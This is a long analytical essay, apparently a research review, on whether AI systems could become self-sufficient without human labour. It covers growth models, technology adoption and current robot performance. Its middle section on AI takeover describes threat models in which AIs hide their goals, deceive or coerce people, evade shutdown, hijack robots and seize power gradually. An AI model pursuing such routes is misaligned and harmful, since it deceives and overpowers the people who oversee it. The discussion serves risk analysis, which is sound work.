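The calculation is easiest when σ is 0.5, because ρ is then −1 and the formula becomes Y = 1/(a₁/Y₁ + a₂/Y₂ + … + aₙ/Yₙ). Suppose there are 20 tasks, each with a weight of 1/20 and an output of 1, so that total output is also 1. If machines make the output of 19 of them, or 95%, free and unlimited, those 19 terms shrink to zero and only 1/20 is left in the brackets. Total output can then rise to at most 20, however good the machines become. With σ at 0.3, the value in the March 2026 version of the paper, the limit is 3.6.

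The same reasoning applies to AI that can do office work but has no robots. Jones and Tonetti estimate that cognitive work accounts for about a third of US output. If AI did all of it for free and in unlimited amounts, total output would rise by less than a fifth, because the other work would continue at its old pace. A later article by Jones, which Conversable Economist summarises, gives an output gain of 19% even if AI replaces half of all inputs. This figure fits the formula if σ is only 0.2.

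Computers provide some evidence that σ is this low. A chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of US business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have switched to it as it got cheaper, and its share would have risen. Studies of how easily machines in general replace labour also tend to find values of σ around 0.5.

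The paper's best-known projection, from its January version, is that output per person would be 4% higher in 2040, and 19% higher in 2060, than if growth had stayed constant. Jones and Tonetti marked that version "Very preliminary — the numbers will change", and in the March version they lowered the 2060 figure to 13%.

Jones and Tonetti worried most about their data. To find out how quickly businesses had automated in the past, they had ChatGPT list essential tasks in each industry and judge how far machines had taken them over by each decade. The results depend heavily on these judgements. Using ChatGPT's figures, they found that machines in US private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. When they halved ChatGPT's estimate of the rate of automation, that minimum fell to 0.1 percentage points.

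Jones and Tonetti also simulated a much faster future, in which machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. In their March version, growth in this scenario approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. If 3% of tasks always do, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which the model assumes people get better at those tasks. The model therefore allows for an explosion, but only after a long wait, because even in the fast case machines take about 40 years to take over the last weak links.

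### Binder's one task in twenty

Binder thinks weak links matter less than this because people can change jobs. If machines can do everything except one task in 20, employers can move workers from the other 19 tasks to the remaining one, so production can grow 20-fold before it runs short of people. By then, he argues, somebody will probably have automated the last task too.

The table uses Jones and Tonetti's formula to check his figure. It shows how many times larger output becomes when machines do 19 of 20 equal tasks in unlimited amounts, assuming that workers start out evenly spread across the tasks and are equally good at all of them.

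| | Nobody changes jobs | Freed workers move to the last task |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed proportions (σ = 0) | 1 | 20 |
| σ = 0.3 | 3.6 | 72 |
| σ = 0.5 | 20 | 400 |

Binder's 20-fold growth matches this model's result for fixed proportions, so his arithmetic is right, and his estimate is even cautious by the model's standards. Moving the workers makes a very large difference in every row.

However, the reply doesn't overturn Jones and Tonetti's forecast, because workers in their simulations already move. Growth is slow in their main case because machines take over tasks slowly. They estimate that machines did 81% of the tasks in US private business in 2023, and had taken over about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year since 1950. At a constant 1.7%, machines would need almost 80 years to reach 95%. The rate rises in the simulations, which would shorten that time, but the simulated economy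 still takes decades to reach the point where Binder's example begins.

His expectation that somebody will automate the last task in time is also optimistic. If output doubled every year, it would grow 20-fold in a little over four years, which isn't long to automate the one task that nobody had yet managed to automate.

The workers also have to be able to do the job. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that people will probably do for decades include rewiring a renovated building, which an accountant can't learn to do in a week. The kind of AI guidance Davidson and Hadshar describe would shorten the training, and many people would move for high wages. If people are available and have several years to adjust, Binder's reply is a good reason to think that a few hard-to-automate tasks would not prevent fast growth.

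Having workers fill the gap doesn't help with self-sufficiency, because the definition assumes that people are absent. If they disappear and no machine can do the last task, that task's output is zero. With σ below one, total output is then zero too, no matter how much the machines produce of everything else. The AIs could use existing stocks for a while, but they couldn't replenish them.

An economy that followed Binder's path might employ as many people as before, all doing the one remaining task, with output at least 20 times higher. Production would still stop without them. Rapid growth in output is therefore poor evidence that AI systems are close to running production without people, unless the number of people they need is also falling.

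### Why the two camps talk past each other

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) traces the disagreement largely to weak links, which economists treat as a serious constraint on growth. He considers Jones and Tonetti's paper a very reasonable account of past automation. But he doubts it will change the minds of people who expect AI to transform the economy, because the model contains nothing specific to AI and a growth economist would have recognised its parts ten years ago.

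Coey lists several things the model leaves out:

- Innovation in the model improves machines across all tasks at once. In reality, companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where the profits are largest.
- Ideas about AI are no different from other ideas in the model, so AI can't speed up its own improvement in particular.
- The settings come from decades of past data, and AI may change some of them, such as how much a given amount of research produces.
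- AI workers could form a separate kind of labour that grows with investment in AI, while the human workforce grows slowly.
- Better machines never make people more productive within a task, although many people now use AI in exactly that way.

Most of these changes would make growth faster, though Coey doesn't calculate by how much and admits that suggesting extensions is far easier than building them. Aiming research at the bottlenecks seems the most relevant to robots, since the last tasks that need people would also become very valuable. But companies would automate the tasks that were expensive to leave to people. A repair that somebody makes once a year in a single mine might never be worth automating, and AI systems without people would still need it.

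*Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) attributes nearly all of its disagreement with Jones to when robots will match a typical person at general physical work. It predicts this by about 2030, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. It interprets Jones's slow case as implying that robots won't reach that level until the 2040s or later. Once they do, it argues, the size of σ would matter much less, because the remaining bottlenecks, such as energy, wouldn't depend on human workers. The post is probably right about the source of the disagreement, but its case for 2030 is weak. It relies mainly on METR's time horizons and claims that the trend carries over to physical tasks, although METR's tasks are mostly in software.

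History supports the economists up to a point. Income per person in the US has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, the car and the computer. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, explain why growth might not stay at that rate. As long as production needs both machines and workers, the scarcer of the two limits output, and the supply of workers grows slowly. Machines that could replace workers completely would remove that limit, and growth would accelerate sharply. They also point out that growth was slower before the Industrial Revolution, so the rate can change.

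AI systems wouldn't need to replace workers in every job to build their own factories and supply chains. Trammell and Korinek show that growth could take off if machines replaced people only in making more machines. Jones and Tonetti's examples of lasting human work also include running a kindergarten, caring for a confused patient at night and playing professional sport, none of which a chip factory needs. The weak links that matter for self-sufficiency are jobs such as rewiring a building.

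### Slow adoption

Machines that can do a job may still take a long time to reach the people who could use them, as earlier technologies did. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the slides for a May 2026 talk, that electricity and computers changed the economy over about 50 years. Self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after several finished a 2005 desert race organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency. He nevertheless expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

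Binder replies that slow adoption would delay an industrial explosion without stopping it. He argues that a few more years hardly matter when nobody knows whether AI that can do all human work will arrive in 2030 or 2050. A few years do matter a good deal to Cotra's forecast, in which everything happens within ten years. Binder also points out that people took up generative AI faster than the personal computer or the internet. But they could use a chatbot on computers they already owned, whereas somebody has to build and deliver a robot, and often rearrange the workplace around it. He restricts his strongest claim about speed to software for much the same reason.

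Cotra answers that the AI industry, including chip factories and their equipment makers, would be quicker than others, with a delay of a couple of years at most. Lee is less sure about the chip factories. He suspects that they have already automated most of their routine work and keep people mainly to fix machines. Those jobs are hard to automate, even if the owners are eager to do it.

Her answer is also weaker for firms further up the supply chain. A mining company or a chemical plant may sell only a small part of its output to chip-makers, and it might wait many years to replace equipment that still works. A few such firms would keep people in the chain, even if every AI company and chip factory automated as fast as it could.

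## The case that an AI takeover would not have to wait for robot factories

AI systems might be able to take over while people still do essential physical jobs, which Lee expects them to do for decades. Almost by definition, an AI would have to be self-sufficient before it could outlive humanity, although people disagree about how much working equipment it would need at the start. It is much more doubtful that an AI would have to be self-sufficient before it could take power, because rulers have always relied on other people to grow their food and make their weapons.

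Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists two broad routes to catastrophe that worry experts, which are losing control of AI and people using very powerful AI as a weapon. AI's dependence on human labour is mainly a safeguard against the first, because in the second the attackers could keep maintaining the machines themselves.

### Why killing everyone might doom the AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn of an AI takeover, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that losing a conflict with a very capable AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts, a group that studies the long-term effects of AI, replied in *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI means transformative AI). The reply points out that both sides can lose a conflict. After killing everyone, the AI would lose its electricity. Its chips would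 also need replacing after five to seven years, and the engineers who knew how to make new ones would be dead.

The post answers several objections. An AI might work out how to run the supply chain by itself, but until it had tried, it would be risking its future on untested skills. Robots with perfect hands would not be enough, since most people have good hands and still can't make a chip. The AI could practise first, but people would notice an AI running its own chip factory much more easily than one lying about its goals. It could force or persuade skilled workers to help, but it would need a great many of them, spread around the world. Finally, an AI might not care about surviving. The post accepts that this is possible, just as some people commit murder-suicide, but argues that an AI without long-term goals would have less reason to seize power.

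The point about practice is weaker if Cotra is right that companies will automate chip factories as fast as they can, because the AI would then practice openly, at its owners' expense, without arousing suspicion. One commenter also complained that the post misses partial solutions because it never tries to solve these problems from the AI's side. The commenter agreed that an AI would need people for some time, and thought the interesting question was how long.

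Researchers at the think tank RAND arrived at the same requirement in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Michael Vermeer and his co-authors, Lathrop and Moon, started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to prove themselves wrong. They asked only whether an AI could succeed, leaving aside whether it would try. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, which quotes the report at length, an AI would need four things:

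- the objective of causing human extinction
- the ability to work through important machinery that computers control
- the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection.

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer writes that an AI without all four capabilities would fail to cause human extinction. People are so numerous and so widely scattered that some would survive almost any disaster. The AI would have to keep acting against them after society had begun to collapse, with no one to maintain it and while its power and data centres were failing. The team considered nuclear war, disease and deliberate changes to the climate. They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons but could not rule out the other two. Vermeer thinks extinction would be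 immensely hard to bring about but that the idea is not absurd. He also thinks somebody could build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to.

The RAND study makes a good case that AI systems could not wipe out humanity while they still needed technicians. It contains much less about how they might gain power before then. According to the study itself, an AI without capable robots could act in the physical world with people's help.

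### Taking power while people do the work

Critics of the RAND study objected that conquerors seldom kill everyone. In May 1940 the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. That is about one death for every 8,000 inhabitants, not counting soldiers killed in the fighting. On this view, an AI would need only enough force to make resistance seem pointless. Once in control, it could take as long as it wanted to build robots and decide afterwards what to do about people.

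The example shows how few deaths a conquest may take, but the Germans also had an army in the country. An AI would need something that could do what the army did. Holden Karnofsky, who has written widely on the long-run risks of AI, tried to explain on his blog, Cold Takes, how AIs without bodies could overthrow humanity. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that they want to and that they work together.

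Karnofsky's argument relies on the number of AI copies and does not require AI that is cleverer than people. Training a model takes far more computing than running one copy, so a company that has just trained a model could use the same amount of computing to run a great many copies. If training took 10^30 operations and each copy needed 10^14 operations a second, the computing used in training could run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky's estimate, based on an earlier report by Cotra, is several hundred million copies, each able to do whatever a person can do remotely from a computer. That would be more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more chips.

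The estimate depends heavily on how much computing each copy needs. If each copy needed a hundred times as much, there would be only a few million of them. That would still be a large organisation, and every member could be as skilled as a well-paid scientist or engineer.

Karnofsky agrees that people could make things harder for the AIs by switching off servers, but he expects a large population of AIs to find places to run that people couldn't easily shut down. Human allies, recruited with money, threats or promises of good treatment later, could own the property. A government might also make a deal with the AIs. He doubts that having many rival AI companies would help if the AIs sided with each other against people. He expects some warning signs, but compares the situation to a revolution, in which people can go from grumbling to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning.

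*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) considers the case in which robotics has lagged behind and AIs still need human labour. Even then, a rogue AI could increase its power by influencing leaders and public opinion, breaking into critical computer systems, or paying people and companies to do things. As long as it was weaker than humanity, it would have good reason to hide its goals.

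The AI wouldn't have to manufacture its own robots either, because it could take over ones that people had already built. Millions of robots already in use could be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries", according to a separate RAND paper. The paper also argues that the benefits of robots are likely to outweigh the risks in most settings, and that existing security practices could reduce the danger if companies applied them properly. Hijacked robots might help an AI seize power, but they would still need spare parts, and the AI would need human workers to keep them running.

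Joseph Stalin took over an existing state by being patient, promoting loyal people and breaking alliances once he no longer needed them. He didn't have to build an economy first, and other people mined the Soviet Union's coal and drove its trains. An AI that followed this path would take over a working supply chain with its workers still in place.

But Stalin was human, and his officials could expect rewards from his rule. An AI's human enforcers might be less reliable, particularly if they suspected that it would eventually replace them. Workers would also have powerful leverage, because many data centres would lose power within days if the staff of power stations and fuel depots stopped work.

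That weapon works only if the workers know what is happening and can act together. A quartz miner who gets the usual wages from the usual company can't tell whether an AI ultimately placed the order. Even when people do know, most keep working under governments they dislike, because they need the money and striking alone is dangerous. So the number of people AI depends on is a poor measure of how safe those people are, since a few hundred engineers who can coordinate may have more power than ten million workers acting separately.

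The argument shows that slow progress in robotics wouldn't by itself prevent a takeover, but it doesn't show that such a takeover is likely. Karnofsky's scenario needs AIs that share a hostile goal, coordinate with each other and avoid being caught for long enough, and he takes the first two as given. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra concludes from this that developers shouldn't put off safety measures until AI is obviously self-sufficient. An AI that tried to take over earlier would probably seek to become less dependent on people, perhaps by manipulating or coercing them into building what it needed, and she suggests watching for signs of that.

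### Ruling first and building robots later

If AI systems took power this way, their need for human labour would still protect people for a while. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a scenario in which AIs build their robot fleet after taking power. Two AI systems announce that they are the new government. More than a few percent of people, but fewer than half, accept them, including the staff of a robotics company who know what the machines can do. A world war follows between the people who accept the new rulers and those who don't, and the AIs' side wins. The survivors lead pleasant, entertaining lives while the AIs quietly build a large fleet of robots and an economy that no longer needs people. Nobody notices, because people no longer have the authority to investigate. The AIs begin to use up the living world, including humans, as raw material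 only after this economy is in place.

This story is consistent with AI Impacts' argument and RAND's third requirement, since the AIs don't kill the people who maintain them until they have replacements. But it is only a story, so it isn't evidence that events would go this way.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) uses a bargaining model to examine what would protect people as the replacements arrived. One possibility is that institutions, such as laws and property rights, would keep people above the minimum they need. In the model, institutions that rest on human leverage are enough only while

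AI's dependence on people + cost of conflict to the AI > share of resources people need

Suppose, using invented numbers, that people need 5% of all resources, which the AIs would gain by getting rid of them. The AIs would lose 4% without human workers and another 3% in the conflict. That is a loss of 7% for a gain of 5%, so they would do better to leave people alone. Once robots had replaced the workers, the AIs would lose only 3%, and people would no longer be protected, even though nobody had changed the law.

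According to the paper, a much larger economy, in which people's share was tiny, would solve the problem only if people's needs shrank as fast as the AIs found new uses for resources. Technology can reduce the land, food and energy a person needs, but only up to a point. The paper also covers the case where an AI can get everything it wants without touching what people have, so people lose nothing when they lose their bargaining power. But an AI that could outbid them for land, energy and materials would leave them with less even if it never attacked them. Laws that still bound AI after people had lost their leverage would protect them, but the model doesn't explain how anyone could create such laws.

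The inequality assumes that AIs treat people only as a drain on resources. AIs that valued human welfare for its own sake would have no reason to take the 5%. For AIs that didn't, a deal with people would be temporary. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* similarly predicts that a self-preserving AI would keep such a deal only until it could take over.

### Rebuilding from a small stock of equipment

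The argument that killing everyone would be suicidal for an AI assumes that it needs most of today's industry to survive. Some people think a very small part of it would be enough. In one thought experiment, every human dies, leaving a single chip that runs an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann. The AI has a solar panel and two robots it can steer. The robots collect another chip and another panel, which makes two AIs. The AIs build more robots out of scavenged parts, and the robots repair each other. Solar panels can work for 30 years. The world contains hundreds of millions of usable chips in homes and data centres, and an AI that couldn't replace them would keep them cool and clean, so they might last for decades instead of five to seven years.

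The robots wouldn't have to be very good. Students have built one for about $20,000 that can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal while a person steers it. The AIs could also try a simpler way of making chips. Chipmakers use lithography machines, which are fast because they print a whole pattern at once. A machine that draws the pattern line by line with a beam of electrons is much easier to build and can make even finer patterns. This is far too slow for a business, but an AI with no competitors could fill warehouses with such machines and accept the slow production.

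The main objection is that the power grid would fail before the AIs could build anything. That is a serious problem for an AI in an ordinary data centre, but not for one that already has its own solar power. An early critic of the thought experiment conceded this and agreed that such an AI could rebuild the supply chains, though painfully and slowly. Many home solar systems shut down when the grid does, but a competent electrician with spare batteries and wire could probably get around that.

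Running a clever AI on one chip and one solar panel would be difficult, however. A powerful data-centre chip draws about 700 watts. A 400-watt panel that averages a fifth of its maximum output supplies 80 watts, so each chip would need about nine panels, as well as batteries for the night. Today's best models also run on several chips. An AI of this kind could still grow by scavenging, but it would have to start with a solar farm.

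The bigger question is whether the chips would last until the AIs could make new ones. Suppose the AIs had 100 million chips that failed at random after an average of six years. About 19 million would be left after ten years, but only 700,000 after thirty. If the average life were 20 years, 22 million would still be working after thirty. Lee guessed that restarting the chip industry might take decades for a humanity with billions of people and a working economy, whereas the AIs would start with two robots. But the AIs could copy every skill they learned, and they could keep some chips in storage as spares.

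The stock might last long enough, but only if the AIs took very good care of it and rebuilt the industry within a few decades. Using electron beams would remove the need for one difficult machine, but the AIs would still need the rest of the supply chain. Relying on the stock would be an enormous risk for an AI that cared about its long-term future, and it could avoid that risk by keeping people alive until the new factories worked. The thought experiment is better evidence that AIs might not always depend on people than that a sensible AI would end that dependence early.

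### Machines that grow

Another way to avoid today's supply chain would be to make machines that copy themselves as living things do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has described a superintelligent AI that could improve itself through its own research and develop advanced weapons that were quick and cheap to build. In Cotra's version, the AIs might eventually run inside microscopic machines that copied themselves within hours out of common elements such as carbon and oxygen. An AI with such machines would not need quartz mines or lithography. It could then kill everyone without also destroying itself, and Yudkowsky's picture of a sudden end would make more sense.

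Fast copying is physically possible, because living things already do it. Davidson and Hadshar point out that a population of fruit flies can double in days and one of rats in about six weeks. At that rate, the rats would multiply roughly 400-fold in a year if they had enough food and space. A rat is a complicated machine that repairs itself, finds its own fuel and reproduces without a factory. Animals also grow brains, which are general-purpose computers, from the food they eat.

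It doesn't follow that anyone could design such a machine. Evolution took billions of years to produce rats, and rats only make more rats. An AI would need something it could control that also produced computing power, tools and energy on demand. Rats also depend on a supply chain, since plants turn sunlight and air into food for them. Bacteria that live on sunlight are closer to self-sufficient, but they don't run software. Lee thinks the science might take decades.

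Very little research exists that would help settle the matter. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* asks for more of what it calls exploratory engineering, in which researchers work out a detailed and plausible path to a technology that doesn't exist yet. In its example, Armstrong and Sandberg took a 1980s design for a self-copying space probe and worked through the physics of using such probes to colonise the universe. Epoch AI wants this kind of work to include explicit assumptions about AI, and to ask how much sooner nanotechnology would arrive if many AIs worked on it at human speed, or a hundred times faster.

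How much AI could shorten the research depends heavily on how much of the time goes to experiments. Suppose the science would take people 30 years, and AI did the thinking a hundred times faster but couldn't speed up the laboratory work. If thinking took up 90% of the time, the project would shrink to a little over three years. If it took up half, the project would still last slightly over 15 years. Better simulations might replace some experiments, and AIs could run many others side by side, but nobody knows how much time that would save for machines of this kind. The experiments would begin in laboratories that people built, supply and mostly staff. Even an AI that planned to do without factories would therefore need human help at the start, and would have to get it without revealing what the work was for.

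## How well robots do factory work today

Humanoid robots can already walk, dance and pick things up, but few of them do useful work. Cotra and Lee disagree about whether the main cause is "bad brains" or bad bodies. Cotra thinks "bad brains" were the main problem for self-driving cars.

Two kinds of experiment help to tell the explanations apart. Developers can run new software on an old robot and measure how much the robot improves. They can also have a skilled person steer the robot by remote control in place of the software. If the person does no better than the software, the problem is probably in the robot's body or the controls.

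### From camera picture to motor command

For decades, engineers programmed industrial robots one movement at a time. An arm that welds car doors returns to the same points all day, and if a door arrives ten centimetres out of place, a simple arm welds in the wrong place. Newer robots use a vision-language-action model, or VLA, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers usually start with a model that has already learned from the web how pictures relate to words, then train it on recordings of robots at work.

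Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a VLA from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. It has about 5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, which makes it small compared with the largest chatbots. Suppose someone tells a robot to clean the kitchen. The robot then repeats a loop:

1. Cameras on the robot's front and wrists supply pictures, and the joints report their positions.
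2. A planning model picks the next small job, such as opening the fridge door.
3. An image generator draws what the cameras should see when that job is done, including how the gripper should hold the handle.
4. π0.7 combines all of this and produces a short series of movements.
5. A simple controller turns the movements into motor commands, 50 times a second on most of the robots. The robot then looks again.

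π0.7 can also work without the generated picture, though the picture helps with unusual instructions.

Part of the network produces a movement by starting from random numbers and refining them in several passes. This tends to settle on one demonstrated route instead of averaging several. If half the people who demonstrated a task moved the arm to the left of a cup and half to the right, a network that averaged their movements would drive the arm into the cup.

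Most of the recordings come from teleoperation. A person steers the arms through a task while a computer stores the pictures and movements. Training then adjusts the network to maximise the average of

log p(recorded movements | recent pictures, joint positions, instruction)

The score is high when the network gives a high probability to what the person did next. A robot trained only in this way can at best match the people it imitates. Its small errors also build up. If its gripper is slightly out of place, the robot is in a position the people never demonstrated, where it is more likely to make another error.

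Good recordings are expensive, so Physical Intelligence wanted to use bad ones too, including failures. It labelled each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When the robot is working, it is told to make fast, high-quality movements without mistakes. As the company added poorer recordings of laundry folding, a model trained with these labels kept improving, while one trained without them could get worse.

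### Practice on real robots

Robots can go beyond imitation by practising. Physical Intelligence had tried this on an earlier model, using reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the results of its own attempts. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, explain the method. The robot loses one point for every time step it takes and a large number of points if it fails. A second network learns to predict the score from what the cameras see, so its prediction is roughly minus the number of steps left. The value of a movement, called its advantage, is then

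advantage = points over the next few steps + prediction afterwards − prediction before

Suppose the prediction for a half-folded shirt is −60, and ten steps later it is −40. The advantage is −10 − 40 + 60 = 10, because the robot used 10 steps to get 20 steps closer to the end. If it had dropped a sleeve and the prediction had fallen to −75, the advantage would have been −25. During training, each movement is labelled good if its advantage is above a threshold and bad otherwise. When the robot is working, it is instructed to make good movements.

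People did a lot of the work in these experiments. They gave the first demonstrations and judged whether each attempt had succeeded. In some attempts, an expert took over when the robot went wrong, and the training treated every correction as good.

Four robots practised folding T-shirts and shorts without human corrections, in two rounds of 300 attempts. Their success rate passed 90% after the first round, and after the second they folded 50% more items per hour than at the start. Assembling cardboard boxes took more help. Each of two rounds had 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 with human corrections. Afterwards, folding and labelling each succeeded within the time limit in about 90% of attempts. Even with a limit of ten minutes, most of the remaining failures happened because the robot ran out of time.

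Practice also roughly halved the failure rate for making espresso and for a harder laundry task, and more than doubled successes per hour. The robots made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded laundry in an unfamiliar home for over two hours without interruption. A factory used some of the boxes for packaging.

In another experiment, the robot had to learn not to fold an orange T-shirt with its collar facing down. The shirt always started in the same position. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot got it right 97% of the time. This is useful for a factory that folds thousands of shirts, but less encouraging for rare repairs, which a robot could not practise 1,200 times.

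### From specialists to one general model

The 2025 robots were specialists, each trained further on one task. Five months later, a single model, π0.7, matched them on the espresso, box and laundry tasks without such extra training. However, its training data included recordings of the specialists' attempts, and it did worse when Ai and colleagues left out recordings of this kind.

π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training data. On new tasks, or known tasks with a robot that had never done them, the rate is 60 to 80%. The company admits that "new" is hard to define, because something similar to a new task may be hidden somewhere in such a large collection of recordings.

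At first, the robot could not do longer unfamiliar tasks, such as cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, when simply asked to. But a person could talk it through the job with instructions such as "open the air fryer", without steering its arms. Physical Intelligence then used those instructions to train the planning model, and the robot could do such tasks by itself about as well as with a coach. If this works for factory jobs, it would be a much cheaper way to teach robots than teleoperation, at least for skills that people can put into words.

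The most informative experiment for the dispute about brains and bodies tested whether π0.7 could fold shirts with unfamiliar arms. The model had learned the task on small, light arms, and Physical Intelligence tried it on a pair of larger, heavier industrial arms that had never folded laundry. Ten of the company's best teleoperators, who averaged 375 hours of experience, tried the same task with the industrial arms, which were new to them too. The teleoperators succeeded 80.6% of the time and π0.7 succeeded 80% of the time.

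People controlled this robot no better than the software did. Most adults can fold a shirt by hand almost every time, so the people in the test presumably failed because of the grippers, the controls or lack of practice. They had never used these arms for this task before, and might have outperformed the software after a few days. The result still counts against the idea that better software alone would make today's robots as good as human workers.

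Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), which covers a model small enough to run on the robot itself, supports Cotra more clearly. The company tested its old and new software on two robots that neither version had seen in its main training. With the most practice data, the success rate rose from 6.7% with the old software to 53.3% with the new on one robot, and from 33.3% to 75.6% on the other. The robots' bodies hadn't changed, so the improvement came entirely from better software. But the company lists unfamiliar tasks and robots with many joints as known weaknesses.

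Physical Intelligence and Google DeepMind ran these tests on their own products and chose the tasks. Comparisons between two versions on the same robot are still fairly trustworthy. When developing an earlier model, described in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), Google DeepMind built a benchmark of 230 tasks for three types of robot and switched between competing versions on the same machine to keep the conditions equal. The absolute success rates may be accurate, but they are a weaker guide to performance in a factory, where the developer can't choose the tasks and the lighting, parts and packaging change without notice.

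### Hands and touch

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, is sceptical that humanoid robots will soon be dexterous. According to a summary of his argument by Clara Collier, who interviewed Cotra and Lee, human touch is so sophisticated that engineers don't yet have sensors to record the signals people rely on when they handle things. If he is right, recording more demonstrations won't help much, because the recordings will leave out those signals.

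Lee finds this persuasive. He says dancing looks difficult but is mostly a matter of physics, whereas a robot picking up something fragile has to apply exactly the right force. People do this using the many touch sensors in their hands.

Collier had also heard the reply to Brooks that a robot hand could make up for a poor sense of touch by adding other sensors, such as infrared. A self-driving car's cameras similarly can't do everything a human eye does, but the car also has radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

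Binder goes further and argues that most work doesn't need a good hand. Amputees have farmed and welded with split hooks, which are two rigid fingers worked by a cable, with no sense of touch. Engineers could also avoid some of the difficulty by bolting a drill to a robot's arm instead of teaching the robot to hold one. Factories require dexterity today partly because people designed them for workers with hands.

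The hook shows what a competent controller can do with crude equipment. But someone wearing one can feel the pull of the cable and the pressure on the arm, and may have a natural hand for delicate work. The wearer also usually has years of experience of how objects behave when touched. A robot that has learned only from pictures has none of these advantages, so the example doesn't fully answer Brooks's point about training data.

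Physical Intelligence's robots are better evidence. They folded shirts, built boxes and made espresso with simple two-jaw grippers, guided by cameras and joint positions, so none of these jobs needed fingertips. Denain and Rivière likewise note that software has often made up for simple hardware, and they expect that the first big markets, such as warehouses and light manufacturing, won't need full dexterity.

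Results with more human-like hands are worse. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) introduced a Google DeepMind model that controls a whole humanoid, including a five-fingered hand with 22 joints. According to The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, which draws on other press reports, the system unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts, tied a bin bag in 44% and sealed a ziplock bag in 40%. Kanishka Rao, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind, called true dexterity a distant goal and said robots learn far less efficiently than people, who adjust after one or two mistakes.

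eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2*, a software vendor's blog post, contrasts the ziplock result with a two-fingered gripper that managed 89.6% on a precise insertion task. It concludes that extra joints made fine work worse. The tasks were different, so the numbers can't establish that, but Google DeepMind itself wrote that multi-finger work "remains challenging".

Either software or hardware could explain the 40%. A hand with 22 joints is hard to control, which better software might solve. But people close a ziplock bag largely by feel, and a camera can't easily see whether the last centimetre has clicked shut. As in the shirt-folding test, experts could steer the same hand to help find the cause. If they sealed the bag nearly every time, the software would be at fault. If they failed as often as the model did, the hand or its controls would need work.

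So far, software seems to have been the main limit on work that suits a simple gripper, and the software is improving quickly. Whether it is also the main limit on work that people do by feel is still unclear. It also matters how much work of this kind a supply chain contains, and Binder is probably right that engineers could design away a good part of it. That would be easier in a new factory than in an old mine or power station, where robots would have to repair equipment built for human hands.

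### A humanoid on a car assembly line

Laboratory tests reveal little about how robots wear out. Figure, an American company that makes humanoid robots, put its second model, Figure 02, to work at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The robot took sheet-metal parts from racks and placed three of them on a fixture, and ordinary industrial arms then welded them. It had about two seconds to place each part within 5 millimetres of its target position.

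Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that the robots ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded over 90,000 parts during the 11-month deployment. Assembly Magazine (2025) gives the same figures and adds that there were two robots. The trade press coverage confirms that the trial took place, but it isn't an independent measurement of how well the robots worked.

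At three parts per car, 90,000 parts is 30,000 loading cycles. Over 1,250 hours, that is an average of 150 seconds per cycle. BMW's line required 84 seconds, and at that speed the same work would have taken 700 hours. The average doesn't prove that the robots were too slow, because they may have spent much of the time waiting for the line, or may have worked slowly only in the early months.

Figure also wanted the robot to load all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles, and to work each shift without anyone having to pause or reset it. The company logged the interventions but published only the targets. With ten-hour shifts, 1,250 hours comes to 125 shifts of 240 cycles each. A robot that just reached 99% would still load parts incorrectly for about two cars per shift. To avoid any interventions, it would have to notice and correct those errors itself.

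Figure says hardware failures were minimal but again gives no number. The forearm failed most often, because it packs three joints and their electronics into a small space that is hard to cool. For its next model, the company removed a circuit board and the moving cables from the wrist. Lee could point out that the most common failure was close to the hand, as he expected. Cotra could answer that engineers found the cause and redesigned the part within about a year.

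The trial was too short to establish how durable the robots were. Together, the two robots ran for about 2% of the 60,000 hours that a full-time employee works over a 30-year career, at around 2,000 hours a year. Figure then retired the model. BMW has remained interested, and Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Retooling & Maintenance at BMW* shows the newer Figure 03 sorting parts at the same plant.

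The claim in the title that the robots contributed to 30,000 cars is accurate but easy to misread, because they did one job, which a person had done before, in a factory where people still did many others. Robots that can do one job well may be very valuable to BMW. Using them this way also fits Lee's prediction that firms will automate most of a job and keep people nearby for the rest.

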